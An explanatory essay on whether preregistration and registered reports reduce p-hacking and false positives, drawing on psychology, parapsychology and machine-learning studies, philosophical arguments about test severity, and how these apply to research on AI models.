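If advance commitment limits p-hacking and selective publication, preregistered studies should have more null results than other studies. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. According to *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier account of the project, the researchers found the ordinary papers by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis" and sampling at random. They counted partial support as a positive result in both groups.

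The figure of 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share t of the hypotheses are true and researchers test each one at the 5% level, the expected share of positive results is

t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

If half the hypotheses were true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 42.5% of results would be positive, close to the rate for registered reports. To get 96% positive results, researchers would need 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. Counting partial support makes positive results easier to get, but it's hard to believe that psychologists are right so often. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

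The evidence for plain preregistration is weaker. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The 44% figure comes from registered reports, and anyone who cites it as evidence for preregistration in general should say so.

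Other comparisons do favour preregistration. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* reports a median effect size of r = 0.16 in preregistered publications and r = 0.36 in others. Only 16 of the 89 preregistered effects came from studies that were explicitly registered reports, so that format can't account for the whole gap. But preregistered studies may have been more common in areas of psychology where effects are small. Van den Akker and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing related studies for comparison.

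The amount of detail in the plan may also matter. PLOS Blogs describes Brodeur and colleagues' study of randomised trials in economics. Registered and unregistered trials showed similar signs of p-hacking, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to have less of it.

Publication bias could also explain why registered reports differ more from ordinary papers than plain preregistrations do. Without a journal's advance acceptance, a preregistered study that finds no effect may never be published, and comparisons of published papers would miss it.

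Parapsychology offers an unusual test of preregistration because most scientists believe that the effects parapsychologists study don't exist. One parapsychology journal reviewed study plans before the results existed, long before psychologists adopted the practice. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes research showing that the studies reviewed this way had fewer significant results than the field's ordinary papers. If psychic effects don't exist, better hypotheses can't explain why the ordinary papers had more.

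### Researchers choose whether to preregister

The researchers in these studies chose whether to preregister, and careful researchers may have been more likely to do it. Suppose careful teams get positive results 50% of the time and careless teams 90% of the time, whether or not they preregister. If careful teams produce 80% of the preregistered studies and 20% of the others, the positive rates will be 58% and 82%. Preregistration will appear to lower the rate by 24 points, even though it has no effect in this example.

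Researchers may also choose the format based on the result they expect. Anne Scheel, cited on PLOS Blogs, observed that a team with an unremarkable result benefits from a registered report because the journal has already accepted the paper. A team with a spectacular result might have done better with a prestigious journal that doesn't offer the format. Teams that doubt an effect therefore have more reason to submit a registered report, which would lower the share of positive results among registered reports even if the format did nothing to stop p-hacking.

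Selection could also hide a benefit of preregistration. If researchers preregister mainly when pilot work has convinced them that an effect is real, preregistered studies will have many positive results because the effects they test are more often real. Van den Akker and colleagues therefore caution that it is difficult to make causal claims from such comparisons.

A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer, and AI research is a good place to run one. Organisers could give 100 teams the same model and question, require half to register a plan first, and compare how often each group reported an effect that didn't exist. They could also use coding agents instead of human analysts, though the result might not apply to people. None of the comparisons above involved studies of AI models, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much preregistration would help in AI research.

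### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers tried the registered-report format in a small computer vision trial in 2019, then in workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, explains that researchers submitted papers without results and ran the experiments after acceptance. They had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that the idea was worth testing, and reviewers judged that argument and the experimental design. The workshop organisers hoped this would weaken the incentive to chase record scores and save other groups from repeating unpublished failures.

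PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers. It doesn't say how many proposals the organisers accepted, so readers can't calculate how many authors completed their experiments. The 2021 workshop included longer talks on three of these papers and a panel on the 2020 authors' experiences. More recent preprints on language models, such as *IatroBench* and *Natural Ungrokking*, also used plans written in advance, but those plans weren't peer reviewed before the experiments.

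Gundersen asked why AI researchers had shown so little interest in registered reports and identified several practical obstacles. The format doesn't suit theoretical or exploratory work, and its second round of review slows down researchers who want to publish a new idea first. Most leading AI conferences meet once a year and review papers once, so authors would have no fixed time to run the experiments between the two reviews.

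He then tried to build a case against any use of registered reports in AI, and concluded that he couldn't. In an earlier survey, he had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, which answers the possible objection that AI research is mostly theoretical. He also cites several failed attempts to reproduce well-known results, in response to anyone who considers the field already rigorous enough. He recommends the format for journals and leaves open whether conferences should adopt it.

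Delay is the most serious of these obstacles for research on closed models, because the provider may retire the model during the review. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a free service that reviews plans independently of journals, tries to shorten the wait by having authors send a short summary in advance so that reviewers can reserve time. It aims to finish each stage of review in days. PLOS Blogs found no figures on how long the service's reviews actually take.

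Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a lighter process for researchers who train models to make predictions. It requires no peer review and has two stages:

| When researchers complete it | What they record |
|---|---|
| Before training | Research question, outcome, input variables, training and test data, changes to the data, performance measure and baselines for comparison |
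| Before opening the test data | Final prediction method, random seeds, settings and computing budget |

The first stage deals with researchers making the task itself easier, which a held-out test set can't prevent. Hofman and colleagues describe an attempt to predict how often people would repost a social-media message. When the researchers predicted only whether a message would get at least ten reposts, accuracy was close to 100%. When they tried to predict the number of reposts, the model explained about 35% of the variation. Few messages reach ten reposts, so a program that always answered "no" would also be highly accurate on the easier task.

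Hofman and colleagues asked practising machine-learning researchers to use the template in a sample exercise, then interviewed them. Several might have overestimated their model's performance without the protocol. This suggests that the template can prevent mistakes, but the interviews can't show how often it does, because everyone interviewed had used it. The template would also suit an interpretability team that trains a probe on a model's activations, because the team could otherwise choose the layer and accuracy measure after seeing the test results.

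### Whether a severe test needs a registered plan

Some philosophers doubt that preregistration makes a test more convincing, even when researchers follow their plans. Supporters often say it lets readers judge how severe a test was, but Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, replies that this depends on what "severe" means.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Hidden attempts make a test less severe because they raise the chance of a false positive. Rubin accepts that a detailed plan can help readers discover hidden attempts.

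Karl Popper measured severity differently:

severity = p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

A test is severe if the hypothesis (h) makes the evidence (e) much more likely than background knowledge (b) alone does. Popper also wanted the evidence to be improbable without the hypothesis, and the test to compare the hypothesis with an accepted rival that predicts a different result. Readers can judge all of this from the published argument, so according to Rubin it doesn't matter whether the researchers thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Other scientists have their own biases and will attack a weak claim.

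Mayo objects that people who pick out favourable results are not sincerely trying to find flaws in their claim. The objection also holds in Popper's own terms, because the severity of a test depends on how much of the evidence readers can see. Suppose the hypothesis is that stating a user's opinion makes a model more likely to agree with it, and that each wording of the prompt has an 80% chance of showing a significant rise in agreement if this is true and a 2.5% chance if it isn't. If the evidence is one wording that worked, the severity is the ratio of these chances, 0.8/0.025 = 32. If the evidence is that at least one of 40 independent wordings worked, that result is almost certain if the hypothesis is true and has a 64% chance if it isn't, so the severity is only about 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6. Readers can't tell which figure applies unless they know about the other 39 wordings.

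Rubin answers that tests of other hypotheses have no logical bearing on a claim about the one the researchers report. That is reasonable if the team claims only that this particular sentence works, but much less convincing if it claims that opinions sway the model in general, because failed wordings would be evidence against the general claim.

Rubin is right that a test can be severe without being preregistered. This can happen if critics choose new questions and a rival theory predicts the opposite result. In AI research, outsiders can often run such a test with few resources while the model is still available.

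Rubin's second argument is that a study whose plan allows deviations is no more transparent, in Mayo's sense, than a study without a plan. Researchers may change an analysis to suit the data, for example when the data violate an assumption of the registered test. They might have made a different change with different data, so nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would give a false positive.

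This is a strong objection to a paper that replaces the registered analysis with a new one, but it matters less if the paper reports both, because readers can see what difference the change made. The registered result may still be unreliable if its assumptions failed. Researchers can reduce this problem by including alternative analyses in the plan. Rubin mentions a proposal to register computer code that automatically analyses the data and outputs a conclusion. A team could run such code on thousands of simulated datasets with no effect and count the false positives, including those that arise when the code switches from one test to another. This would suit experiments on language models well, because scripts already carry out most of the steps.

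### Good plans, fragile results and bad measures

Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder, but argues that even perfect plans won't solve the replication crisis. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design can change a result. Researchers therefore have a reason to register whichever design they expect to produce a new result, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug may look better against a sugar pill than against a placebo that imitates its side effects, and a company can register the first comparison. Contradictory studies can then accumulate even if each team follows its plan honestly.

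This could easily happen with language models. If ten teams each registered a different version of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, they could publish ten conflicting papers without any p-hacking.

Those papers would still be more useful than ten papers with hidden searches. Readers could compare the designs and try to work out which choices made the difference, and a registry would help them find studies that the teams never published. A team can also register many versions together, as Vaccaro recommends. Maziarz lists this among the alternatives, along with testing only for effects large enough to survive changes in design. His argument shows that preregistration isn't a complete solution, but it would be worth doing even if it removed only some of the false results.

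A plan also can't fix a weak theory or a bad measure. Besançon and colleagues point out that researchers can preregister flawed work, and that preregistration offers no clear way to develop a good theory. If the researchers who tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers had registered that test and followed the plan, they would have reached the same misleading result. With a registered report, reviewers could have asked for composite numbers before anyone ran the experiment.
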